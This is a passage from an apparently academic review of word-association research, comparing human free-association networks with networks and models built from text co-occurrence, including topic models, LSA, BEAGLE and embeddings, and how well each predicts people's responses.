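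Psychologists more often classify relations between the things that words stand for. Rabbits and carrots are thematically related because they figure in the same situation. Rabbits and hares are taxonomically related because they are things of the same kind, and so are rabbits and animals, because one category contains the other. The linguists' and psychologists' distinctions often agree, but a researcher who goes by word class would count the thematic pair "rabbit" and "carrot" as paradigmatic, because both words are nouns and both fit "she bought a ...". This difference helps to explain why descriptions of free association can seem to conflict. In Dutch data, people respond mostly with nouns to cues of every word class, which looks paradigmatic, but most of their responses name something from the cue's situation, or a part or visible quality of the thing the cue names.

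Many psychologists now use a scheme with four broad types of relation. *Can GPT-4 Recover Latent Semantic Relational Information from Word Associations?* (De Deyne, Liu and Frermann, 2024) illustrates them with responses to "dog". "Cat" is taxonomic, "tail" is a property, "park" belongs to a situation, and "friend" is introspective, meaning that it expresses a feeling or evaluation. Introspective responses are rare. The types also overlap. For example, human coders labeled "brilliant" a property of "genius", while GPT-4 labeled the two words synonyms, and either label is defensible. When two trained coders labeled the five most common responses to about 500 English nouns, they agreed on the broad type for 88% of the pairs and on a more detailed type for 81%.

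### Neighbors from text and neighbors from people

Utsumi built networks from the non-fiction part of the British National Corpus, using the South Florida cues as nodes, and compared them with the South Florida associations. Some of these networks link words that occur in the same documents, and others link words that occur within two positions of the same words. Both types derive their edges from cosines, so neither is a plain co-occurrence network. The document-based networks are closer to direct co-occurrence, because words can share a document only by appearing in it together. The table gives the neighbors of "lemon", with Utsumi's count of the paradigmatic ones.

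| Source of the edges | Neighbors of "lemon" | Paradigmatic |
|---|---|---|
| Shared documents | juice, pepper, parsley, grate, sauce, butter, seasoning, onion, chicken, mayonnaise, cook | 0 of 11 |
| Shared neighboring words | orange, carton, lime, seasoning, orange juice, fruit, zest, juice, mayonnaise, tomato, vinegar | 3 of 11 |
| Free association | lime, sour, orange, tree, fruit, yellow, car, lemonade, peel, apple, squeeze | 5 of 11 |

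The shared documents were apparently recipes. Shared neighboring words add other fruit, and the human responses mix fruit with properties, actions and an idiom (a "lemon" is also an unreliable car). "Yellow" and "sour" appear only among the human responses, as the knowledge view predicts for obvious properties. This is only one cue, however. For "violet", shared documents and free association each give three paradigmatic neighbors out of six, and shared neighboring words give five.

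In *Using a high-dimensional graph of semantic space to model relationships among words*, Jackson and Bolger (2014) tested whether a single co-occurrence network contains both kinds of evidence. They collected about 98 million words of Reddit comments, removed function words, misspellings and words that occurred only once, and linked every pair of words that shared a paragraph. This network had 58,901 words and 54 million edges, or about 1,850 neighbors per word. They also built a smaller network that linked only words that were adjacent in the cleaned text.

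Jackson and Bolger measured association by the weight of the direct edge between two words, and similarity by how much their neighbors overlapped. They had no firm reason to prefer one formula, so they computed 105 variants and trained a small neural network to combine them. With either graph, the neural network separated related from unrelated pairs with about 90% accuracy, compared with 74% for LSA trained on the same comments.

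A harder test used 144 word pairs that earlier researchers had sorted into associated only (mold, bread), similar only (table, bed), and both (aunt, uncle). The neural network classified 60% of them correctly with the side-by-side graph and 58% with the paragraph graph. LSA reached 39%, not far above guessing. No single measure exceeded 50%, but the best combination of two reached 63%, and 48 of the 50 best combinations paired a direct edge with an overlap of neighbors. Direct edges and shared neighbors therefore provide complementary evidence, and a researcher can get both from the same graph.

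The exact percentages are less reliable, because Jackson and Bolger tried a great many combinations on 144 pairs and call this part of their work exploratory. LSA was also at a disadvantage, since it supplied a similarity score while the graph supplied 105 measures.

The neural network missed some pairs of opposites, classifying "right" and "wrong" as unrelated, as well as "live" and "death". Opposites are also difficult for any method that relies on shared context. "Hot" and "cold" both describe soup, weather and water, so their neighbors overlap much as those of synonyms do. Jackson and Bolger point out that "hot" and "cold" are alike in that both are temperatures, and that people may judge their similarity differently depending on what else is on the list. An association network records that people answer one opposite with the other, but its edges do not show that the words are opposites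 either.

### How people explain their responses

One way to label the edges is to ask the people who produced them. For *WAX*, Liu, Cohn and colleagues (2022) gave 1,100 English cues to online workers, with ten workers for each cue. The workers gave up to three responses to a cue and immediately wrote a sentence explaining each response. This produced 19,228 explanations for 15,337 distinct cue-response pairs. Other workers then sorted a sample of 725 explanations into 16 types of relation.

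The explanations show that a single edge can stand for several relations. Three people answered "cold" to "igloo". Two of them described an igloo as cold, while the third explained that you can build one when the weather is cold. Of the 87 labeled pairs with more than one explanation, 51 had the same type of relation every time, as with "grater" and "cheese". The other 36 had between two and five types. An association network adds these responses together, so the weight of the edge from "igloo" to "cold" combines a property with a precondition.

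Liu and colleagues' sample is a poor guide to how common each type is. They left out explanations that followed a stock pattern, such as "A is a type of B", to make the set harder for computer models, so the sample contains too few category names. The four most common types make up 52% of the sample, and the workers who assigned the labels agreed only moderately. The label "thematic" is also narrower than usual, because workers were told to use it only when no other situational label fitted. Responses that name a place or an action would count as thematic in most other research but have their own labels here.

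Workers also explained their responses after giving them. A worker who wrote that men playing bagpipes often wear kilts knew the two were connected, but may not have known what brought "kilt" to mind. The data are therefore better evidence of which relations people recognize than of how they search memory.

### A matched comparison in Dutch

Association networks and text networks usually differ in vocabulary and amount of data, and either difference can change a network's shape. De Deyne, Verheyen and Storms (2016), in *Structure and Organization of the Mental Lexicon*, matched both. Their associations came from the Dutch branch of Small World of Words, where 100 people gave three responses to each cue. Their text came from newspapers, magazines, web pages, Wikipedia, film subtitles and recorded speech. They kept the 11,252 words that occurred in both sources, which left 2.41 million responses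 and 83.87 million text links. They then randomly sampled the text links so that each word had as many text links as responses.

The text links come from a program that parsed every sentence and connected words that stood in one of eight grammatical relations, such as a verb and its object, or two nouns joined by "and". The results may therefore differ for a network that links words appearing within a fixed window of text.

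In such a network, the most frequent links of "coffee" include the verbs "drink" and "serve". The word "and" joins "coffee" to "tea", "pastry" and "soda", so grammatical links also connect things of the same kind. Sentences such as "coffee is a drink" link it to the name of its category. The adjectives include "strong", "fresh" and "black", which distinguish one cup of coffee from another, and this is consistent with the argument about yellow bananas.

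| | Associations | Text, matched | Text, full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses or links | 2.41 million | 2.41 million | 83.87 million |
| Share of possible edges that exist | 0.64% | 0.91% | 6.11% |
| Average neighbors per word | 71.5 | 102.9 | 687 |
| Communities | 506 | 70 | 157 |
| Average words per community | 25 | 147 | 77 |
| Words in no community | 380 | 1,721 | 512 |

Most of the difference in density comes from the amount of data. The full text network is 9.5 times as dense as the association network, and 28 times as dense as a version with first responses only. Cutting the text down to the matched size reduces its density by a factor of 6.7, to 1.4 times that of the association network. (The chapter's prose gives larger ratios than its table supports.) De Deyne and colleagues suggest that the remaining difference arises because most text links are syntagmatic, and a word can combine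 with many others. Another explanation, from the retrieval view, is that people who say the first words that come to mind tend to settle on the same strong responses, whatever else they know.

#### Hubs

The biggest hubs in the association network include "water", "money", "food", "car" and "pain". In the text network they include "big", "new", "year", "other" and "human". De Deyne and colleagues think that the association hubs reflect basic human needs. The hubs in English associations are similar. *The Topology of Semantic Knowledge* (Dubuisson, Eckmann and colleagues, 2013) reports that 313 cues in the South Florida network led to "food", 295 to "money", 271 to "water" and 251 to "car".

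De Deyne and colleagues also compared how central each word was in the two kinds of network. The correlation was .45 to .46 for in-strength, the total weight of the edges that lead to a word, and .32 to .34 for PageRank, which gives more weight to edges from central words. They argue that the most central words in the two networks should match closely if people learn associations mainly from language.

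This is weaker evidence against the text view than it looks, because De Deyne and colleagues calculated the hubs from raw counts, before applying PPMI, which gave frequent words an advantage. "New" can describe almost any noun, and "year" is common in newspapers. A fairer test would compare the hubs after correcting both networks for word frequency.

#### Communities and emotional tone

To find communities, De Deyne and colleagues used a program that accepts a group of words only if it would be unlikely in a comparable random network. A word can belong to several groups or to none. The program found 506 communities in the association network and 70 in the matched text network. The association communities were small enough to separate some meanings of a word, while the text communities were mostly too broad to do so. For example, the Dutch word "bank", which can mean a bank or a couch, belonged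 to one community about finance and another about furniture in the association network.

The program also grouped small communities into larger ones. At the top level, it divided the association network into two parts, and the most central words in one of them had negative connotations. De Deyne and colleagues compared ratings of how pleasant people found 3,642 of the words, and the averages for the two parts differed reliably, by between 0.19 and 0.33 points. This difference is small, roughly a quarter of a standard deviation if the two parts are about equal in size, so many words in the "negative" part must be more pleasant than many in the other. The negative part also contained abstract and cultural words such as "knowledge", "school" and "religion", and De Deyne and colleagues warn that several factors may explain the division.

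Emotional tone may affect many edges even though introspective responses are rare. Someone who answers one unpleasant word with another has not named a feeling, so a coder would label the response as some other relation. Enough such responses would make unpleasant words cluster in the network, even if coders labeled none of the edges as emotional.

#### Categories

If the networks were organized taxonomically, some communities should match everyday categories such as birds or tools. De Deyne and colleagues had member lists for 13 categories, compiled by asking 100 people to name as many members as they could. For each category, they scored the best-matching community from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match).

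| | Associations | Text, matched | Text, full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven natural categories, average | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Six categories of artifacts, average | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Reptiles | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Birds | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Musical instruments | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.59 |

Neither kind of network matches the categories well, and neither is consistently better. In the association network, the fruit community contained "juicy", "pick" and "summer" as well as fruit, and the bird community contained "beak", "nest" and "egg". De Deyne and colleagues conclude that thematic relations are a major part of the structure of both networks.

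The scores may exaggerate the point. The 13 categories contain only names of things, while the networks also contain verbs and adjectives. A community that includes "juicy" loses points even if it contains every fruit. Category names lower the scores in the same way. For 8 of the 13 categories, the most central word not on the list was the category's own name, such as "bird" or "tool". People often respond with the category name when they know little else about the cue, and "bird" was the most common response to "swallow". Such responses are evidence of taxonomic knowledge, but the test counts them as errors.

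The choice of edges also affects the result. Dubuisson and colleagues kept only pairs of English words in which each was a response to the other, and obtained much tidier groups, such as "molecule", "atom", "electron", "nucleus", "proton" and "neutron". Even then, one group consisted of "hopeless", "romantic", "worthless" and "useless", presumably because people complete the phrase "hopeless romantic".

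### How well the Dutch networks match judgments of relatedness

De Deyne and colleagues also asked people to rate how related pairs of words were on a 20-point scale, with about 17 raters per pair. They then correlated these ratings with random-walk relatedness in each network. A correlation of 1 would mean that the network's scores rise and fall exactly in step with the ratings.

| Pairs | Example | Number | Associations | Text, matched | Text, full |
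|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same concrete category | hamster, mouse | 4,437 | .590 | .361 | .370 |
| Same abstract category | kindness, helpfulness | 694 | .660 | .375 | .433 |
| Same broad domain | butterfly, eagle | 1,470 | .824 | .653 | .718 |
| Thematic | rabbit, carrot | 126 | .827 | .504 | .523 |

The association network does better on all four types of pair, although the full text network has 35 times as much data. Even the version of the association network with only first responses does better than the full text network on all four, with about one hundredth as much data. The full text network does only a little better than its small sample, so a shortage of text is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap.

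Random walks helped most in the sparsest network, which used only first responses. There, they raised the correlation for thematic pairs from .567 with plain cosines to .802. With three responses, they raised it less, from .769 to .827, and very slightly worsened the result for concrete pairs. This suggests that indirect paths mainly fill in edges that the association task did not capture.

De Deyne and colleagues also compare the rows of the table, and conclude that the networks represent broad domains best, then thematic relations, then distinctions within a category. This conclusion is less secure than one based on a comparison within a row. Any two birds are fairly similar, so ratings within the bird category have a narrow range, which lowers the correlation even if the network is equally good. The broad-domain pairs also include pairs from different categories, which are easier to tell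 apart.

The largest gap is for thematic pairs, at .827 against .523, which is surprising if text mostly records which words combine. The reason may be that random-walk relatedness depends on all the paths from each word. The text network could contain an edge from "rabbit" to "carrot" and still give the pair a low score because their other neighbors differ. The set of thematic pairs is also small, and it does not test thematic relations alone because it includes a standard list on which some pairs are near-synonyms.

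#### Abstract and concrete words

If associations draw on images and other experience outside language, the association network should have its greatest advantage on concrete words. De Deyne and colleagues suggest that the text network does poorly on these words partly because speakers leave out obvious properties. Their figures only weakly support the prediction of a greater advantage on concrete words. With cosines, the association network leads the full text network by .26 on concrete pairs and .19 on abstract ones, as expected. With random walks, the leads are .22 and .23, so the advantage is no greater on concrete pairs.

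When De Deyne and colleagues use random walks, all the networks match the ratings better for abstract pairs than for concrete ones. This may be partly because the abstract set mixes emotions and virtues with crimes, diseases and sciences, some of which are not very abstract. The comparison also concerns similarity within categories, so it does not test Gruenenfelder and colleagues' suggestion about abstract and concrete words.

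### Small-world structure

A small-world network has short paths between most pairs of words and a much higher clustering coefficient than a random network with the same number of nodes and edges. Networks built from text also have this structure, so it is not by itself good evidence that a network resembles human memory, even though a search could use it to reach distant words quickly while staying mostly among related ones.

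Utsumi found small-world structure in the South Florida network and in all 24 text networks, including those based on shared documents and those based on shared neighboring words. When edge direction is ignored, the South Florida network has an average path of 3.04 steps and a clustering coefficient of 0.187, compared with about 0.005 in a random network. In the eight text networks that Utsumi describes in most detail, average paths range from 2.8 to 3.9 steps and clustering coefficients from 0.23 to 0.34. The Dutch association and text networks also all have small-world structure.

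Utsumi's text networks are clustered partly because their edges link words that appear in similar contexts. If "lemon" shares most of its contexts with "lime", and "lime" with "orange", then "lemon" and "orange" probably share many contexts too, which completes a triangle. In an association network, triangles can form when several people answer each of three related words with the other two.

Mark Steyvers and Joshua Tenenbaum looked for a difference in the hubs instead. As Utsumi recounts, they reported in 2005 that both association networks and networks built from LSA were small worlds, but that only association networks were scale-free. In a scale-free network, the share of words with $k$ edges follows a power law,

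$$P(k)\propto k^{-a}$$

where $a$ is a constant. Most words then have few edges and a handful have enormous numbers. Steyvers and Tenenbaum took the absence of this pattern as evidence against LSA as a model of human memory.

Utsumi used formal statistical tests where Steyvers and Tenenbaum had judged the pattern by eye. Counting the edges that lead to each word, the South Florida network did not fit a pure power law either. It fitted a truncated one better,

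$$P(k)\propto k^{-a}e^{-\lambda k}$$

in which the extra factor makes the very largest hubs rarer. Of the 24 text networks, 13 fitted a pure power law best and 11 a truncated one, and some had almost the same distribution as the associations. The result depended on how Utsumi weighted and compressed the table of counts, so a failure by one version of LSA says little about text models in general.

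One measure of shape, hierarchy, did vary with the kinds of relation in a network. In a hierarchical network, the neighbors of a hub have few edges among themselves, because the hub connects separate groups. Utsumi used a dictionary-like database to classify each edge as syntagmatic or paradigmatic, and found that networks with more paradigmatic edges tended to be more hierarchical. The correlation across 25 networks was .48, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation, too little to infer the relations in a particular network from its shape.

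## Whether text statistics can account for human associations

If people's associations come from the language they have heard and read, a program given only a corpus should predict how people respond to a cue word. Researchers test this by giving a program the cues from a collection of human word associations and checking whether its top-ranked word is the most common response. The program ranks words without seeing any responses, although researchers often try several settings and keep the ones that score best.

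Lin, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *CLAD*, describe an early study by Spence and Owens, who paired concrete cue nouns with their most common noun responses. For comparison, they paired the same cues with unrelated nouns that were just as frequent in a corpus of a million words. The associated pairs appeared together much more often than the unrelated ones. Direct co-occurrence therefore carries some information about associations, but picking the right response out of thousands of candidates is much harder than telling associated pairs from unrelated ones.

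### How often a corpus yields the most common response

Wettler and Rapp counted the words that appeared within 12 positions of 100 cues in 33 million words of English, including newspaper articles, parliamentary debates, an encyclopedia and scientific abstracts. They ranked the words by dividing each count by a power of the word's frequency in the corpus. The top-ranked word matched the most common human response for 17 of the 100 cues, while the average participant in the Minnesota data gave the most common response for about 37. For 35 cues, none of the 1,008 participants had given the top-ranked word. A typical participant gave about six responses that nobody else gave.

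| Cue | Most common response | People | Program's answer | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| black | white | 751 | white | 751 |
| long | short | 758 | term | 0 |
| earth | round | 130 | rare | 0 |
| stove | hot | 235 | kitchen | 16 |
| bed | sleep | 584 | combustion | 0 |

According to Wettler and Rapp, an unrepresentative corpus explains about half of the predicted answers that no participant gave. "Combustion", for example, came from abstracts of energy research. "Long term" and "rare earth" are stock phrases, so their words score highly in a count of nearby words. "Stove" looks more like the yellow banana example, since writers seldom need to say that a stove is hot, but a single cue is weak evidence.

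Of the 17 correct answers, 11 are opposites or natural counterparts, such as "bitter" and "sweet" or "man" and "woman". Even if direct co-occurrence mainly reveals words that combine, it can also reveal opposites, because people often mention both in one sentence. Lin and colleagues cite two teams of researchers who argued that people learn to connect direct opposites for this reason, and that corpus counts support this explanation.

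Rapp later used the British National Corpus, with 100 million words of writing and speech, and counted words up to 20 positions from the cue. He ranked them by the log-likelihood ratio, which measures how strong the evidence is that two words are connected:

$$G=2\sum O\,\ln\frac{O}{E}$$

The sum runs over four counts: how often both words occur together, how often each occurs without the other, and how often neither occurs. $O$ is the observed count and $E$ is the count expected by chance. In the invented banana corpus, "peel" occurred with "banana" ten times and a misspelling occurred with it once, yet PMI was higher for the misspelling. The log-likelihood ratio is about 106 for "peel" and 17 for the misspelling, because ten co-occurrences are much better evidence than one.

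With this measure, Rapp's program found the most common Edinburgh response for 27 of 100 cues, and the average Edinburgh participant gave it for 28. The gap narrowed partly because the program's score rose from 17, and partly because the human score fell from 37, as the Edinburgh participants agreed with each other less than the Minnesota students had.

Matching an average person is also a modest standard, because any one person gives many unusual answers. Bel Enguix and colleagues tested a plain co-occurrence network on 5,910 Edinburgh cues. They linked neighboring nouns, verbs and adjectives in the British National Corpus and answered each cue with the word linked to it by the heaviest edge. On average, 6.2 of the 100 participants had given the network's answer, compared with 5.8 who agreed with a typical participant. Yet by their breakdown of responses, a program that always found the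 most common response would have matched at least 19 people per cue. The network found the most common response for one of the ten example cues they list, again with "black" and "white".

Bel Enguix and colleagues' network followed the human pattern in one respect, matching more people on cues where people agree with each other. It also did better on rare cues than on common ones, which they attribute to common words having more meanings. It had an unfair advantage on the rarest cues, because every cue they tested occurs in the corpus, while some participants may never have come across a word like "quaff".

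Griffiths, Steyvers and Tenenbaum, in *Topics in Semantic Representation* (2007), gave three methods exactly the same data. They used the TASA corpus, a collection of texts that American students read between first grade and the first year of college. Without function words and very rare words, it came to 4.2 million words in 37,651 documents. The first method simply counted shared documents, and the second was LSA. The third was a topic model, which describes each document as a mixture of topics. A topic is a list of probabilities for words, and the model learns it from which words turn up in the same documents. "Characters", for instance, was a likely word both in a topic about printing and in one about plays. The probability of a response $w_2$ to a cue $w_1$ is

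$$P(w_2\mid w_1)=\sum_z P(w_2\mid z)\,P(z\mid w_1)$$

where $z$ runs over the topics. The cue makes some topics more likely, and each topic then contributes its own likely words.

| | Words in corpus | Measure | Cues | Most common response found | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wettler and Rapp, English | 33 million | nearby words, corrected for frequency | 100 | 17% | 37% |
| Wettler and Rapp, German | 21 million | same | 100 | 19% | 22.5% |
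| Rapp | 100 million | nearby words, log-likelihood | 100 | 27% | 28% |
| Griffiths and colleagues | 4.2 million | shared documents | 4,471 | 10% | – |
| Griffiths and colleagues | 4.2 million | LSA | 4,471 | 12% | – |
| Griffiths and colleagues | 4.2 million | topic model | 4,471 | 16% | – |

The last three rows can be compared with each other, but not easily with the rest. Griffiths and colleagues had much less text and a broader set of cues, though their programs chose among only about 4,500 candidate words, while Wettler and Rapp's English program had 72,000. All the scores are far above chance, which is about 1 in 4,500 in Griffiths and colleagues' test. The right word is often near the top even when it does not come first. Its median rank was 18 for the topic model, 31 for LSA and about 50 for shared documents.

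More text helps only to a limited extent. *Evaluating Vector-Space Models of Word Representation* (Nematzadeh, Meylan and Griffiths, 2017) repeated the test with word2vec and GloVe, another program for learning word embeddings. With plain counts of co-occurrence, the median rank of the most common response was 21 on TASA and 23 on English Wikipedia, which has almost 500 times as many words. With one version of word2vec, the median rank improved from 26 on TASA to 21 on Wikipedia. The best result was a median rank of 11, from ready-made GloVe embeddings trained on 6 billion words. Wikipedia is a different kind of text as well as a larger one, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size, but it suggests that a shortage of text was not the main problem.

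Test sets have improved since then. Evert and Lapesa's *FAST* presents a set of cues and responses, carefully sampled from the Edinburgh and South Florida collections, for testing corpus models.

### Two obstacles for models based on distance

Griffiths and colleagues also argued that some models could not reproduce human associations no matter how much text they were trained on. LSA and other embeddings represent each word as a point in a space and treat nearby words as related. But human associations appear to violate rules that hold for distances. The psychologist Amos Tversky had made the same argument about similarity judgments in the 1970s.

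One such rule is symmetry, meaning that the distance or cosine between two words is the same in either direction. Human associations are often asymmetric. In the South Florida data, according to Lin and colleagues, 69% of participants answered "bird" to "canary", but only 6% answered "canary" to "bird". Griffiths and colleagues found that for 86% of associated pairs, one direction was at least ten times as strong as the other. The asymmetry is real, but the exact ratios mean little because the weaker response is missing from the data for most of these pairs.

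The topic model can produce asymmetric answers because a common word like "beer" appears in many topics and a rare one like "keg" in few. It predicted the stronger direction for 79.8% of the lopsided pairs. But guessing that the more common word is the response is correct for 79.4%, and the difference is not statistically significant. A text model can therefore have the right kind of asymmetry, but these results don't show that the topic model has learned anything about direction beyond word frequency.

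The other rule is the triangle inequality. For any three points,

$$d(x,z)\le d(x,y)+d(y,z)$$

so two points that are both close to a third cannot be very far from each other. "Asteroid" is close to "belt", and "belt" is close to "buckle", yet people do not connect "asteroid" with "buckle". In terms of cosines, the rule says that if two words each have a cosine of 0.9 with "belt", their cosine with each other must be at least 0.62. At 0.7 the minimum falls to about −0.02, which is hardly a constraint at all.

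A spatial model can keep "asteroid" and "buckle" apart by placing "belt" at some distance from both, but it then understates two real associations. In LSA, "buckle" still had the 41st highest cosine with "asteroid" out of 4,470 words, ahead of "impact" and "shower". The topic model avoids this because "belt" can be likely in both a topic about space and a topic about clothes. If "asteroid" belongs only to the first and "buckle" only to the second, the model can link both to "belt" without linking them to each other.

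A plain co-occurrence network avoids both obstacles. Two words linked to a third need not be linked to each other, and dividing a co-occurrence count by the cue's frequency gives a different weight in each direction. The objection applies to models that represent words as points in a space and predict responses from the distances between them.

### Choosing a response

*In Defense of Spatial Models of Lexical Semantics* (Jones, Gruenenfelder and Recchia, 2011) replies that the distance between two words differs from the probability of giving one as a response to the other, because a participant has to choose one word from many candidates. That probability can depend on which word is the cue, even though the distance is the same in both directions. The paper adds Luce's choice rule without any preference for common words, so that the probability of a response is its cosine with the cue divided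 by the sum of the cosines between the cue and the candidates closest to it.

Suppose the cosine between "stork" and "baby" is 0.3. If the cosines of the closest candidates for "stork" add up to 6, the probability of answering "baby" to "stork" is 0.3/6, or 5%. "Baby" has more close neighbors. If their cosines add up to 20, the probability of answering "stork" to "baby" is only 1.5%, although the cosine between the two words is the same. In one of the models that Jones and colleagues tested, "baby" was the 22nd closest word to "stork", while "stork" was the 9,279th closest to "baby".

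The BEAGLE model starts by giving every word a random list of numbers. Each time a word occurs in a sentence, the program adds the random lists of the other words to a running total for that word. Words that occur with the same words end up with similar totals. With the choice rule, BEAGLE predicted the direction of asymmetric pairs about as well as word frequency and the topic model did, and so did a simple measure of direct co-occurrence. LSA performed at chance. Jones and colleagues present their result as proof that a model based on distance can produce asymmetric responses, though not every such model will.

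They are less convinced that associations violate the triangle inequality at all. The inequality allows "asteroid" and "buckle" to be fairly far apart, and the two may still be related in memory even though nobody gave one in response to the other. When they kept only triples in which people had linked all three pairs, stronger first and second links went with a stronger third (a correlation of .42). But this selection excludes the disputed cases, which are triples with a missing link, such as "asteroid", "belt" and "buckle". Griffiths and colleagues had kept these triples and treated a missing response as no association. Response counts can't show which treatment is closer to the truth, because a distant 50th choice and a completely unrelated word both get a count of zero.

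Nematzadeh and colleagues found that a choice rule does not make every embedding match the asymmetries in human associations. They used a similar formula to turn the output of word2vec and GloVe into probabilities, then compared the direction and size of each asymmetry with the South Florida data. The correlation never rose above .20 for word2vec. For GloVe it ranged from .32 to .48, depending on the corpus, and for the topic model trained on TASA it was .49. When two links in a triple of words are strong, people often produce a weak third link. The topic model and plain co-occurrence counts reproduced this pattern, but word2vec and GloVe never did. GloVe might have done better with other settings, but a programming error limited the tests to the defaults.

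### Mixing direct co-occurrence and shared context

Gruenenfelder and colleagues tested whether a model's responses together form a network shaped like the one people's responses form, as well as whether the model predicts responses to single cues. They built networks from the South Florida data by linking two words if the share of people who gave one in answer to the other was above a threshold. Because any threshold is arbitrary, they used six, ranging from at least two people to 13% of people. They ignored the direction and weight of the links.

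They then trained four models on TASA. LSA, BEAGLE and the topic model can all relate words that share contexts but never meet. The fourth measured only direct co-occurrence, as the proportion of documents containing either word that contain both:

$$\text{POC}_{ij}=\frac{f_{ij}}{f_i+f_j-f_{ij}}$$

Here $f_i$ and $f_j$ are the frequencies of the two words, and $f_{ij}$ is the number of times they occur in the same document. If one word occurs 100 times, the other 50 times, and they occur together 30 times, the value is 30/120, or 0.25. The value falls whenever one word occurs without the other, which is consistent with research on learning in which an association depends on how well each event predicts the other.

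Gruenenfelder and colleagues applied Luce's rule to each model's output, this time with an adjustable preference for common words. They built networks from the predicted responses and compared them with the human networks in their distribution of edges among words, average path length, and clustering.

None of the four models matched all three. Clustering was the main problem, and no setting fixed it. The models based on shared context gave too much, and direct co-occurrence gave too little. Jones and colleagues had found the same pattern in their 2011 paper, using one threshold and no preference for common words:

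| Source of the network | Clustering coefficient | Compared with a random network |
|---|---|---|
| South Florida responses | .187 | 43 times as high |
| LSA with choice rule | .352 | 73 times |
| BEAGLE with choice rule | .290 | 59 times |
| Direct co-occurrence with choice rule | .092 | 19 times |

Suppose that "wine" and "apple" rarely appear together, but both often appear with "red", "taste" and "healthy". A model based on shared context links "wine" to "apple", which completes a triangle with each of the other three words. A measure of direct co-occurrence leaves all three triangles open. Human responses evidently complete some triangles of this kind and leave others open.

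Gruenenfelder and colleagues found a similar pattern for clustering when they measured direct co-occurrence with PMI and with windows of 5 and 15 words. The results were also similar when they tested most of the models with a Wikipedia corpus and with the Edinburgh responses.

Gruenenfelder and colleagues then mixed the models in pairs, in proportions of 25%, 50% and 75%. For example, a network of 50,000 word pairs with 70% direct co-occurrence and 30% LSA would combine the 35,000 strongest pairs from direct co-occurrence with the 15,000 strongest from LSA. An even mixture of direct co-occurrence with either LSA or the topic model matched the human network on every property. A mixture of 75% BEAGLE and 25% direct co-occurrence came close, but its paths were slightly too long.

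A mixture has an extra setting to adjust, which could explain its success. As a control, Gruenenfelder and colleagues mixed the shared-context models with each other, and all of those mixtures still had too much clustering. Mixing therefore does not automatically help, but this control does not fully rule out the extra setting as the explanation. Averaging two models that both have too much clustering cannot produce the right amount, whereas averaging one that has too much with one that has too little often can. The successful mixtures also matched path lengths and the distribution of edges, which is better evidence for them. However, Gruenenfelder and colleagues picked the best versions by their fit to the South Florida network and did not test them on a second collection.

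Another test measured how many of the five most common responses to each cue appeared among a model's top guesses. Direct co-occurrence alone found about 16% of them in 8 guesses and 37% in 56 guesses.

| Shared-context model | Its share of the mixture | 8 guesses, alone | 8 guesses, mixture | 56 guesses, alone | 56 guesses, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSA | 50% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 38.3% | 38.0% |
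| BEAGLE | 75% | 18.5% | 19.3% | 37.6% | 41.2% |
| Topic model | 50% | 25.3% | 23.4% | 47.2% | 47.8% |

Mixing barely changed these scores, except for BEAGLE with many guesses, so the case for a mixture rests mostly on how well it reproduces the shape of the network. Matching that shape doesn't guarantee predicting the right words, since even the best mixture missed more than half of the common responses after 56 guesses.

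The data fit Gruenenfelder and colleagues' view that people switch between two sources. But because the data combine many people's answers, they would look much the same if some people relied mainly on one source and some on the other, or if everyone had a single store containing both kinds of connection. Gruenenfelder and colleagues also accept that someone may yet find a single model that does as well, perhaps one that includes how the things words refer to look and feel.

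### Whether exposure creates the links

A corpus could predict human associations perfectly without having caused them. "Bee" and "honey" may appear together in text because people already connect them, or because bees make honey and both writers and participants in association studies know it. Lin and colleagues, who built a database of Chinese associations from more than 400 million words of text, explicitly take no position on whether co-occurrence causes associations or the reverse.

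An experiment can test whether word statistics create associations by controlling which words people hear together. Vallampati, Unger and colleagues (2020), in *The Semantic Network*, had four-year-olds and adults listen to sentences containing new words. Some new words appeared in the same sentences as a familiar word. Others never appeared with the familiar word but appeared with the same words it did, as "soda" and "milk" both appear with "drink". The researchers then tested for new links by tracking where participants looked and asking them to label things. Adults formed both kinds of link, while children linked only words that had appeared together.

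This is better evidence for learning from text than any hit rate, because the participants had no earlier knowledge of the new words and no experience of what they stood for. It also fits Gruenenfelder and colleagues' mixture, since adults can evidently learn from both kinds of evidence. The children's results are a problem for Landauer and Dumais, who suggested that schoolchildren gain most of their vocabulary indirectly, from how words relate to many others. But four-year-olds are younger than the readers Landauer and Dumais had in mind, and may need more than a short session to pick up shared context. The experiment shows that exposure can create links, but not how many of an adult's existing associations arose this way.

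Wettler and Rapp's theory also requires associations to influence text, because it assumes that people write the words that come to mind by association. Planchuelo, Buades-Sitjar and colleagues (2022) partly tested this in *The Nature of Word Associations in Sentence Contexts*. They gave 32 Spanish students cues from a list of 600 words and asked them to write a meaningful sentence with each cue. From 2,081 sentences, they collected 12,484 pairs of a cue and another content word in its sentence. For example, one participant described dance as a form of positive body expression, so "dance" was paired with "be", "form", "positive", "body" and "expression".

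Only 13% of these pairs appear in the largest Spanish collection of free associations. Some of the gap is unavoidable, because a sentence needs verbs like "be" that nobody gives as an association. But the low figure suggests that most words people write near a cue are not ones they would give in response to the cue alone, which helps explain why text is such a noisy guide to responses.

Planchuelo and colleagues were mainly interested in emotional tone. Pleasant cues led to somewhat more pleasant sentences, but the cue's rating accounted for under 6% of the variation in the other words' ratings. Among the pairs that also occur in the free-association collection, it accounted for 25%. These figures support the claim that words linked by free association resemble each other in tone more than words that merely share a sentence. That is weaker than the paper's own claim that emotional similarity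 is a crucial mechanism behind word association.

### What hits and misses imply for the three views

When text statistics correctly predict a person's response to a cue, the corpus contained enough information to find that response. Even the simplest counts beat guessing by a wide margin, which is strong evidence that associations and text are related. But these scores are much too low to support the claim that text contains nearly everything in an association network. Language models learn from far more text and can answer cues directly, though their answers also reflect other influences, such as later training and the prompt.

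The programs' misses support the knowledge view only if they occur most often where it predicts, on properties too obvious to mention, such as the heat of a stove. Griffiths and colleagues noticed something similar with "rice", whose most salient properties are not the ones that show up in how people use the word. But "combustion" and "long term" are failures of other kinds, and none of these researchers sorted the misses to find which kind is most common. Until someone does, a low score is only weak evidence that associations draw on experience outside language.

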